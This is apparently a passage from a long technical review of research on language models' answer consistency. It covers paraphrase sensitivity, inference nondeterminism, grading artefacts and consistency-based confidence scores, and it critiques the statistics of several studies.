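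Lunardi and colleagues also suspect memorisation, because more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and not statistically significant.

Bad paraphrases could also explain the changed answers here. Lunardi and colleagues take the increase in distinct answers with every added paraphrase as a sign that the paraphrases were good. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whether or not it keeps the meaning. They also told GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, to complete any sentence fragment naturally. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how an unfinished passage continues, so completing the passage can change which option fits. They plan to check the paraphrases by hand, and until someone does, the 15% to 30% is an upper estimate of how often wording alone changed the answers.

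### Whether larger models are steadier

The six Qwen 3 models allow a fairly clean test of size because they belong to one family. This table gives the percentage of questions on which a model's label for the original wording differed from its majority vote, without long reasoning:

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
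| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.7 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent. This holds up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model was slightly less stable on three of the four benchmarks. The smallest model's low figure on SimpleQA is not meaningful evidence against the trend, because the model declined 90% of the original questions.

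They also report that long reasoning before the answer improves consistency. It did so at every model size on TruthfulQA and the two mathematics benchmarks, but on SimpleQA it made four of the six models less stable, and the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it probably helps less when the model has to recall an obscure fact.

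de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, reach the opposite conclusion about size. They gave seven open models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics, each in eight versions. These included a paraphrase, a version with the facts reordered, longer and shorter versions, and versions set in a classroom or a business. Two of the model families give these stability rates:

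| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (30 and 235 billion parameters) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405 billion parameters) | 50.7% | 67.1% |

De Zarzà and colleagues emphasise that the smaller Qwen model is steadier than the larger one. In the Hermes family, the larger model has the higher stability rate, although its changes are also larger on average. The Qwen result rests on only 19 problems. The percentages match 121 and 106 stable results out of 152, a gap of 15.

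Their measure also only loosely tracks whether an answer changes. They calculate the embedding similarity between a model's solution and a reference solution, and call the model stable if rewording moves this similarity by less than 0.05. A solution could easily pass despite ending in a different number, or fail because it reaches the correct answer by another method. One of the eight versions also adds a contrast with a different scenario, which they acknowledge does not strictly preserve the meaning.

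The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their Qwen 3 models cover different size ranges. Faghih and colleagues compared models with up to 32 billion parameters, while de Zarzà and colleagues compared one with 30 billion and one with 235 billion. Stability may improve with size among small models and then level off, as it does above 14 billion parameters in the Qwen 3 figures.

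Across model families, a model's size is a poor guide to its consistency. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B were both 74% consistent on MMLU-Pro. On MATH, Llama 3 70B was slightly less consistent than Llama 3.1 8B.

Lunardi and colleagues found that more accurate models were more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). They say they can't fully explain the second result, but the accuracies they report suggest a reason. On each benchmark, six of the small models have almost the same score as one another, such as 22% on one benchmark and 27% on another. That would happen if all six always chose the same option number. They would then be perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance, which could produce much of the negative correlation.

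### Equal accuracy, different answers

An average score also doesn't show which questions a model gets right, so two models with the same score may not be interchangeable. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%.

Yang and Wang describe this as models that each get seven out of ten questions right but differ in which seven. The disagreement rate alone doesn't establish that, because two models could fail the same 30% of questions and still disagree on every one of those by choosing different wrong options.

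They also argue that the disagreement reflects systematic differences between the models, because the prompts were fixed and the decoding was deterministic. That setup rules out random sampling as a cause, but not sensitivity to wording. When Nalbandyan and colleagues changed only the instructions on MMLU-Pro, 29% of Llama 3.1 70B's answer pairs disagreed. One model's answers under two instructions can therefore disagree about as often as two strong models' answers under the same instruction. Separating the two causes would require giving both models several wordings of each prompt and counting the disagreements that persist.

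Whatever its cause, the disagreement can change the results of research that uses models to label texts. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads health records and notes whether each patient had a bad reaction. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on their scale:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses reactions mainly among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
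| Misses reactions mainly among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the best estimate. The other two make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes depend on the treatment, so they distort the comparison between the groups.

They then repeated the analysis of a real trial of a reading programme in American primary schools. Human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and the estimated effect was 0.44. When eight language models graded the essays instead, the estimate ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. The effect was still positive with every model, so the basic conclusion didn't change. But the model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120b, did not produce the estimate closest to the original.

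In a second reanalysis, about economic news on Russian state television, the conclusion depended on the model. Some models reproduced the original finding that the coverage tends to credit officials with good news, while others suggested that it tends to blame them for bad news.

### Preference and toxicity scores

A preference benchmark compares responses to the same request, so it doesn't check a model's response to one wording against its response to another. Suppose a model advises one person to freeze leftover rice and advises another, who asks in different words, never to freeze it. If both replies are clear and friendly and the competing replies are poor, the model can win both comparisons even though its advice is contradictory.

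RobustAlpacaEval addresses part of this problem. As Alkaeed and colleagues describe it, Cao and colleagues took requests from the preference benchmark AlpacaEval, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and reviewed the paraphrases by hand. Models' performance differed by up to 45% between equivalent wordings. A user who tried two of the ten wordings would typically notice a much smaller gap than the one between the best and the worst. If researchers pick the best and worst wording separately for each request, chance alone can produce a large gap.

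If a model scores lower after a request is reworded, it may have written a worse reply, or the judge may have applied a different standard. To test the judge, researchers can keep two replies fixed, reword only the request and see whether the judge still prefers the same reply. They can also reword one of the replies without changing its content. The same tests apply to reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score replies. If a reward model favours certain phrases, training a chatbot with it can teach the chatbot to use those phrases without improving its answers.

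With toxicity, the average matters less than the worst wording. Suppose a model writes abusive text in reply to 2% of prompts. If the same requests always cause it, however people word them, then 2% of requests are dangerous. If instead each of ten wordings of every request has an independent 2% chance of causing it, then

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

of requests have at least one dangerous wording. A benchmark that uses one wording per request reports about 2% in both cases.

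The classifier that rates the text can be inconsistent too. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a commercial sentiment service and found that its rating often changed when only a place name changed. A toxicity classifier that also reacts to details that should make no difference could rate an insult as harmless because it contains no swear words. It could also make a stable model look unstable by rating two equivalent replies differently. Giving the classifier several rewordings of the same reply would reveal such errors without involving the model that wrote it.

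### When one wording is enough

Developers often use benchmarks to compare models, and a single wording of each question is usually enough for this. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original wording was a good guide to how models compare on average across paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues ranked their models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

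A tau of 0.9 still means that about 5% of model pairs swap places, which is 28 of the 561 pairs that 34 models form. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for a change of a few points to reverse them. The ranking is less reliable for models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between. For example, Nalbandyan and colleagues note that the difference between Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro can be one point or twelve, depending on the order of the answer options.

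HELM, the Stanford leaderboard, has included robustness tests for years. According to Nalbandyan and colleagues, they cover typos, other character-level changes and a small number of contrast sets. A typo leaves nearly all the wording intact, so a model can pass that test and still fail on a paraphrase. Contrast sets usually contain small edits that change the right answer, and test whether the model changes its answer correctly. They usefully complement paraphrase tests, because a model that gives every question the same answer would pass any consistency test but fail this one.

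## Separating inconsistency from low accuracy, random variation and grading errors

A low consistency score can have causes other than sensitivity to wording. An inaccurate model's errors may be scattered across wordings, which can look like sensitivity to wording. A model may also give different answers to the same prompt, or a grading program may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

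### How small differences in accuracy grow

If a model answers each of k wordings correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its strict accuracy is p^k. Over six wordings, a model with 86% accuracy has a strict accuracy of 0.86^6 = 40%, and one with 96.4% accuracy has a strict accuracy of 80%. The gap between the models grows from about ten points to 40, although both models' errors are independent across wordings.

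These are the accuracies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 on FormInv, a test in which Thomas and Thomas asked nine models to judge theorems true or false. The main version has 50 theorems, each with about six rewordings.

| Model | Accuracy | Strict accuracy if errors were independent (six wordings) | Observed strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
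| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

Theorems have 7.3 wordings on average, including the original. With that number, the formula gives 33% for Haiku and 76% for DeepSeek V3, an even larger gap.

A test by Thomas and Thomas shows that accuracy explains most of the 32-point gap they observed, which they first present as something that accuracy conceals. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the items 10,000 times, which keeps the model's accuracy the same but breaks any connection between wordings of the same theorem. The shuffled marks produced a gap of 40.3 points, larger than the observed one.

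On average, the real strict accuracies were about nine points higher than the shuffled ones, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. A model that fails one wording of a theorem is therefore more likely to fail its other wordings, which is a sign of consistency. A perfectly consistent model would get either every wording of a theorem right or every wording wrong, so its strict accuracy would equal its accuracy.

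Strict accuracy is easier to interpret when it is placed between these two reference points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both score 82%, but GPT-4o's score is well above what independent errors would produce, while DeepSeek V3's is barely above it. With only 50 theorems, each theorem is worth two percentage points, so this difference isn't enough to call GPT-4o the more consistent model, but it shows that two models with the same strict accuracy need not be equally consistent.

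### The Invariance Gap

Thomas and Thomas also propose a score they call the Invariance Gap. If p is the share of a theorem's wordings that the model answers correctly, then

IG = √(p(1 − p)).

The gap is the standard deviation of the model's results when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and is highest, at 0.5, when the model is right half the time. A model that gets six of seven wordings right has a gap of √(6/7 × 1/7) = 0.35.

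For a single theorem, the gap can be calculated from the accuracy p, so it adds no information. It even loses some, since a model that gets one of seven wordings right also has a gap of 0.35.

The average gap over many theorems adds some information beyond average accuracy. In the invented ten-question test, Models A and B are both 80% accurate, but Model A's average gap is 0 and Model B's is 0.4. Thomas and Thomas found a correlation of −0.965 between average gap and accuracy, and later say that the algebra makes such a correlation inevitable. Models A and B show that this is slightly overstated. But when models get most wordings right, as they did in their study, more errors usually mean a larger gap.

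On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the correlation weakened to −0.415 and was no longer significant. The average gap rose from 10.1% to 22.2%, which Thomas and Thomas take to mean that invariance failures become more severe as theorems get harder. The formula for the gap could produce both results by itself, because the gap grows as accuracy falls towards one half, and additional right answers make it larger on theorems that a model gets mostly wrong.

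### Counting only what the model first gets right

To separate sensitivity to wording from ignorance, Thomas and Thomas restrict the count to theorems that the model answers correctly in the original wording. The Conditional Inconsistency Rate is

CIR = theorems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording / theorems right in the original wording.

The results here exclude rewordings that an audit had flagged as faulty. Of the 43 theorems that all the models answered correctly in the original wording, DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for two (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 18 (41.9%).

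On an extended set with 84 shared theorems, the rates were 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku. This set contains the original 50 theorems, although Thomas and Thomas call it independent. If the 43 are among the 84, the rates on the other 41 are about 15% and 41%, so the difference between the models is smaller on new theorems but still large.

They argue that the rate avoids the compounding problem because every theorem in it is one that the model gets right. That is true only of the original wordings. Suppose two models answer all the originals correctly, but one has a 1% chance of error on each rewording and the other a 5% chance. With six rewordings and independent errors, their rates are

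1 − 0.99^6 = 6% and 1 − 0.95^6 = 26%.

A four-point difference has again become one of about 20 points. With twelve rewordings, the rates would be 11% and 46%, so rates from studies with different numbers of rewordings aren't directly comparable. The average share of rewordings that a model gets wrong, on questions it first got right, would not grow with the number of rewordings.

On the 43 shared theorems, the models' accuracy over all wordings ranged from 87% to 97%. The models were equally accurate on the original wordings but not on the rewordings, so the conditional rate partly magnifies a difference that ordinary accuracy would also show.

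Lucky guesses can also inflate the inconsistency rate. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 theorems and always judges them correctly, but guesses at random on the other 20. It will be right on about ten of those in the original wording, and these ten will be included in the denominator as if the model knew them. The chance of also guessing correctly on six rewordings is 1 in 64, so nearly all ten will count as inconsistent. The inconsistency rate will be about 11%, even though the model is consistent on every theorem it knows. Requiring correct answers to two or three wordings before a theorem counts as known would reduce this error.

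In their workshop abstract for FormInv, Thomas and Thomas called the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy". The full paper withdraws this claim and says that the rate still tracks capability. Across nine models, the rate's rank correlation with accuracy on the original wordings was −0.57. This isn't statistically significant with so few models, but it doesn't support the idea that the two are unrelated.

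Evidence from another kind of test suggests that the link between inconsistency and low accuracy is real. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures how often models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. This flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on separate questions from the same benchmarks, and −0.89 with accuracy on other benchmarks. Compounding within a question can't explain these correlations, because the two measures came from different questions. More accurate models may be more stable, so a good consistency score can correlate with accuracy as long as it adds information that accuracy doesn't provide.

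### When "true" is always the right answer

Every theorem in the main FormInv test is true, so a program that answered "true" to everything would have a Conditional Inconsistency Rate of 0 and a strict accuracy of 100%.

As a check, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems by making one small change, such as dropping a condition. They then reworded the true and false versions, which gave 316 true items and 350 false ones. Two models took this test:

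| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy on true items and accuracy on false items | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| CIR on true theorems | 12.8% | 39.6% |
| CIR on false versions | 6.7% | 14.6% |

Neither model always answers "true", since that would give a score of 50% in the first row. Thomas and Thomas conclude that rewording more often makes a model reject a true theorem it otherwise accepts than accept a false one. But a slight preference for answering "false" would produce the same pattern, because it would cause more errors on true statements than on false ones. Averaging the two rates for each model gives 27% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Haiku is still much less stable, but the difference falls from 27 points to 17.

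This check doesn't include DeepSeek V3, the model with the lowest rate. An earlier pilot included it and tested five false statements, each in five wordings. DeepSeek V3 called eight of the 25 items true, more than any of the other seven models, while Haiku called only two true. Part of the 37-point gap between them on true theorems may therefore reflect DeepSeek V3 leaning towards "true" and Haiku towards "false".

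Thomas and Thomas say the pilot showed the same pattern as the larger check for all the models. But DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o judged only three of the five false statements (60%) correctly in every wording, compared with 82% of the true theorems. Five statements are too few to tell whether the pattern holds for these two models, and the full test on DeepSeek V3 would be more informative.

### When an identical prompt brings a different answer

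Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

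A server usually processes several users' requests together. The size of this batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so slightly change the probabilities the model computes. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the modified version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Accelerating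 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that this solution works within one type of processor but doesn't guarantee the same result on another.

Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer, as with "Queens" and "New York City". *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) sent each prompt 50 times with greedy decoding. The text of the outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but an LLM judge rated them equivalent more than 99% of the time. On tasks like these, random variation would explain very little of a flip rate of 10% or 20%.

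Models that reason at length are less predictable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format, and FP32, which stores numbers more precisely. These are the standard deviations of accuracy over the 12 set-ups, in percentage points:

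| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH-500, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0 |

AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, which helps explain why the first column is so much higher than the second. But the deviation of a total score can also understate how much individual answers change, because gains and losses on different questions cancel. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. A long chain of reasoning contains many such choices, and any of them can change the reasoning that follows.

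Small differences can also grow over the course of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models were still highly unreliable over several turns at temperature zero. A paraphrase test may therefore need little correction for random variation on short questions but a lot on long reasoning or conversations.

### The repeat-prompt baseline

Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same English questions twice to see how much its answers changed without any rewording. With this repeat-prompt baseline, disagreement between wordings counts as an effect of wording only if it exceeds disagreement between repeats.

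Suppose a model answers Canberra 90% of the time to one wording and 60% of the time to another, and otherwise says Sydney. Two answers, one to each wording, disagree with probability

1 − (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 42%.

Two answers to the first wording disagree 18% of the time, and two answers to the second 48% of the time, which averages 33%. Rewording therefore adds only nine points. In general, if P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the two wordings, then

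disagreement between wordings − average disagreement between repeats = ½ Σ_a (P(a) − Q(a))².

The difference is 0 only if each answer is equally common under both wordings. The formula also shows why researchers should repeat both wordings. If they had repeated only the first, they would have subtracted 18% from 42% and attributed 24 percentage points to the rewording.

Thomas and Thomas initially repeated only the original prompts, at temperature 0, and found almost no variation. They then sampled eight answers to each item at temperature 0.7, and called a flip systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to a rewording were correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.4% of the theorems it was counted as knowing had a systematic flip, and 37.5% had a flip of any kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Random sampling therefore explains few of the flips. But a model can reliably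 answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly without knowing the theorem, so these results don't show that the models knew those theorems.

They also claim that Haiku's 95% confidence interval, 23% to 50%, doesn't overlap with any other model's. It does overlap with the interval they give for DeepSeek R1, 8% to 31%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally stable, but the evidence that Haiku is worse than R1 is weaker than they say.

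### Rewording as a baseline for other effects

Comparing against repeats of the same prompt accounts only for random variation. Tests that change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, also need a paraphrase for comparison, as tests of translation do. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference wasn't significant, so the 14.9% figure doesn't show that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

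They compared both baselines on 100 patient cases, each with three yes-or-no decisions about care, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language uncertain or made it colourful, which gave 24 comparisons:

1. Collect ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, at temperature 0.7.
2. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ, and average this over the cases.
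3. Mix the 20 answers for each case, divide them at random into two groups of ten and measure again. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Count the edit as an effect if the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones.

Fourteen of the 24 comparisons passed this test. In 12 of those 14, the effect wasn't significantly larger than that of a paraphrase that changed a similar number of tokens where possible. Yang and colleagues warn that the two tests use different statistics and that the paraphrase test is more demanding, so part of the drop from 14 to two may come from the method. Even so, an effect larger than random variation may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

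Whether a result is significant also depends on how much the model's repeated answers vary. Swapping the gender shifted the two models' answers on one decision by almost the same amount, 0.0201 and 0.0192, but the shift was significant only for the 70B model, because its repeated answers varied less. Reports should therefore give the effect size along with the test result.

### How many repeats to run

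When a model's result on each question is either right or wrong, its variation has three parts. Let p_iw be the chance of a right answer to wording w of question i, and p_i the average over that question's wordings. The total variance is

variance of p_i over questions + average variance of p_iw over wordings + average of p_iw(1 − p_iw).

These parts come from question difficulty, wording and chance. In the Canberra example, p_iw is 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, so wording contributes 0.0225 and chance 0.165. The squared Invariance Gap would be their sum, 0.1875, most of which comes from chance.

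Researchers can't separate the last two parts if they run each wording only once. *Brittlebench* (2026) runs each wording once and acknowledges that its estimate of prompt sensitivity is therefore only an upper bound. A few repeat runs on a random sample of questions could show roughly how far the bound is from the true value.

Some published estimates of random variation are very small because they capture only shifts that affect a whole run. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that differences between repeated runs explain 1.2% of the variance in scores when it compares reasoning strategies, and 0.6% when it compares models. But about a quarter of the variance remains unexplained after its analysis accounts for the questions, the systems and the runs. If a model gets one question right in the first run and a different one right in the second, that variation is part of the unexplained quarter.

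Beyond a certain point, repeating the same questions doesn't help. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. An intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between tasks, which repeats can't remove. Unlimited repeats would therefore remove at most 41% of the variance when the correlation is 0.59, and 5% when it is 0.95. To reduce the rest, researchers need more tasks.

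The small number of questions also limits the precision of FormInv's results. Thomas and Thomas calculate that a strict accuracy of 75% on 50 theorems has a margin of error of 12 points. The margin is far larger for a single type of rewording. They emphasise that Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the rewordings that reversed a comparison, such as changing √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, while GPT-4o failed none. The percentages in this category are multiples of 8.3, which suggests that Sonnet failed two of 12 items.

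*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions, wordings or repeats reduces random error, but the choice of scoring method affects every result. If a grading program can't recognise a correct answer in a certain format, it makes the same mistake on every run, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the error.

### When grading errors look like inconsistency

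Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from grading. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates that changed the instructions, the option labels or the requested answer format. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual method takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would write something else. If the template asks for an answer that begins "I have chosen option", the model will give most of its probability for the first word to "I", and comparing the options' probabilities may mean little.

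On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and an LLM judge compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Gemma-2's knowledge of science can't have varied as much as its accuracy did under the first method.

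An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Judges can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 when it was also the judge, but 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

The new grading also made the ranking of the models more stable. Hua and colleagues averaged the rank correlations between every pair of templates. They also had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

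| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows cover only the four open models, because the usual scoring method was not available for the others. Hua and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA with judge scoring, but this includes the three commercial models. For the four open models alone, it was only 0.50, so their ranking still depended considerably on the template.

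They conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Their evidence supports this for average scores and, on most benchmarks, for model rankings, but not for individual questions. Across all six benchmarks, correctness stayed the same on only 73% of questions. MATH is the clearest example. The models kept nearly the same order in every template, yet GPT-4.1-mini's result changed on 32% of the sampled questions. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average was almost constant, but its result changed on 14%.

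Grading errors may make the share of unstable questions somewhat too high. If 1% of the students' final grades were wrong, independently of one another, about 11% of questions would appear unstable across the 12 templates even if the model were perfectly stable. The students agreed with one another less on NarrativeQA, where the answers are phrases about a story, than on any other benchmark.

These tests also leave the wording of the question unchanged. One SimpleQA template, for instance, tells the model to channel its inner detective, then gives the original question. Better grading probably also removes some false inconsistency from paraphrase tests, but Hua and colleagues' results can't show how much. For MATH, they also changed the solved examples in the prompt, so the 32% may not be due to the layout alone.

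Hua and colleagues assumed that greedy decoding made the outputs deterministic, so they didn't report a repeat-prompt baseline. The templates may therefore not have caused all of the changes. Running one template 12 times and grading those answers in the same way would show how many changes occur even when the template stays the same.

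## Whether consistency scores predict correct answers and measure understanding

Researchers can calculate a consistency score without knowing the right answers. If the score also predicted which answers are right, it would be useful wherever there is no answer key. Consistency and correctness are probably related, because a factual question usually has only one right answer, and a model that keeps changing its answer must be wrong some of the time. But a model that repeats the same misconception every time also gets a high score.

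### Predicting which answers are right

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared four ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using 16 models and six benchmarks. The first is the model's own rating of its confidence, from 0 to 100. The second is how often its answers agree when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, and the third is how often they agree across several paraphrases. The fourth, the paper's own method, is Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), which puts a neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 follows the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

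Each model answered every question 30 times without such a sentence and 30 times with one, at temperature 1. If P(a) is the share of answers that are a without the added sentence, and Q(a) the share with it, then for short answers

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ_a (P(a) − Q(a))².

The subtracted term is the disagreement beyond what repeating the same prompt produces. For example, if a model answers Canberra 90% of the time without the sentence and 60% of the time with it, and Sydney the rest of the time, C3 is 0.91.

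Wu and colleagues report AUROC and calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they group questions with similar scores and average the gap between score and accuracy over the groups. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, that group's gap is 0.3. These are some results on a revised version of SimpleQA, with the calibration error before the AUROC:

| Model | Own rating | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | C3 |
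|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.559 / 0.456 | 0.239 / 0.762 | 0.249 / 0.752 | 0.203 / 0.742 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.744 / 0.511 | 0.301 / 0.850 | 0.283 / 0.868 | 0.136 / 0.864 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.699 / 0.462 | 0.202 / 0.838 | 0.219 / 0.821 | 0.114 / 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.526 / 0.538 | 0.172 / 0.635 | 0.198 / 0.608 | 0.231 / 0.674 |
| Mistral Large | 0.720 / 0.464 | 0.628 / 0.761 | 0.655 / 0.734 | 0.202 / 0.824 |
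| Average of all 16 | 0.778 / 0.490 | 0.393 / 0.792 | 0.411 / 0.773 | 0.166 / 0.823 |

The models' own ratings were no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. C3 had by far the lowest average calibration error, but its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of repeating the prompt, and for five of the 16 models its AUROC was lower. A method can improve its calibration error without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model gets 5% of questions right, a score of 0.05 for every answer is perfectly calibrated. Most models get most of these questions wrong, so a method that gives low scores has an advantage on calibration error.

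The reported scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A model that picks at random from ten cities, with or without the added sentence, has a C3 of about 1, because its answers are spread in the same way both times. Small models that guess on SimpleQA should therefore get high scores and be badly calibrated. Yet Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of only 0.049, so its scores must have been low unless it was right far more often than small models usually are. Wu and colleagues may have rescaled the scores or calculated them differently. They also tested a simpler score, the chance that an answer given without the sentence matches one given with it. This score doesn't reward guessing, since it is 0.1 for the model that picks from ten cities and 0.58 in the Canberra example. Its average results on SimpleQA were close to C3's (0.155 and 0.813).

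The paraphrase results have a more serious problem. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, the AUROC for paraphrases was exactly 0.020 below that for repeated prompts, and the calibration error exactly 0.015 above it, for every one of the 16 models. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same differences 16 times. On SimpleQA and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, each model's results also shift by almost the same amount on every measure. Wu and colleagues don't explain this. On the other three benchmarks, the differences vary as one would expect, and the average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for paraphrases. This is weak evidence that paraphrasing predicts correctness less well than repeating the prompt.

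How well any of these methods works depends heavily on the questions. C3's average AUROC was 0.917 on SVAMP but 0.597 on a multiple-choice statistics exam. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the stable wrong answers on the exam to misconceptions the models share. Some may instead be grading errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's calibration error of 0.818 on the exam implies that it was right at most about 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have written its answers in a form the grader couldn't read.

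They also use C3 to find questions that models answer correctly but inconsistently, and suggest that the models memorised these or matched surface patterns. They set the boundary between consistent and inconsistent at the median C3 over all questions, so about half the questions count as inconsistent however stable the models are. C3 adds text to a prompt instead of rewording the question. Random web text worked almost as well as sentences on the topic (AUROC 0.801 on SimpleQA), so C3 may partly detect how easily irrelevant text distracts a model.

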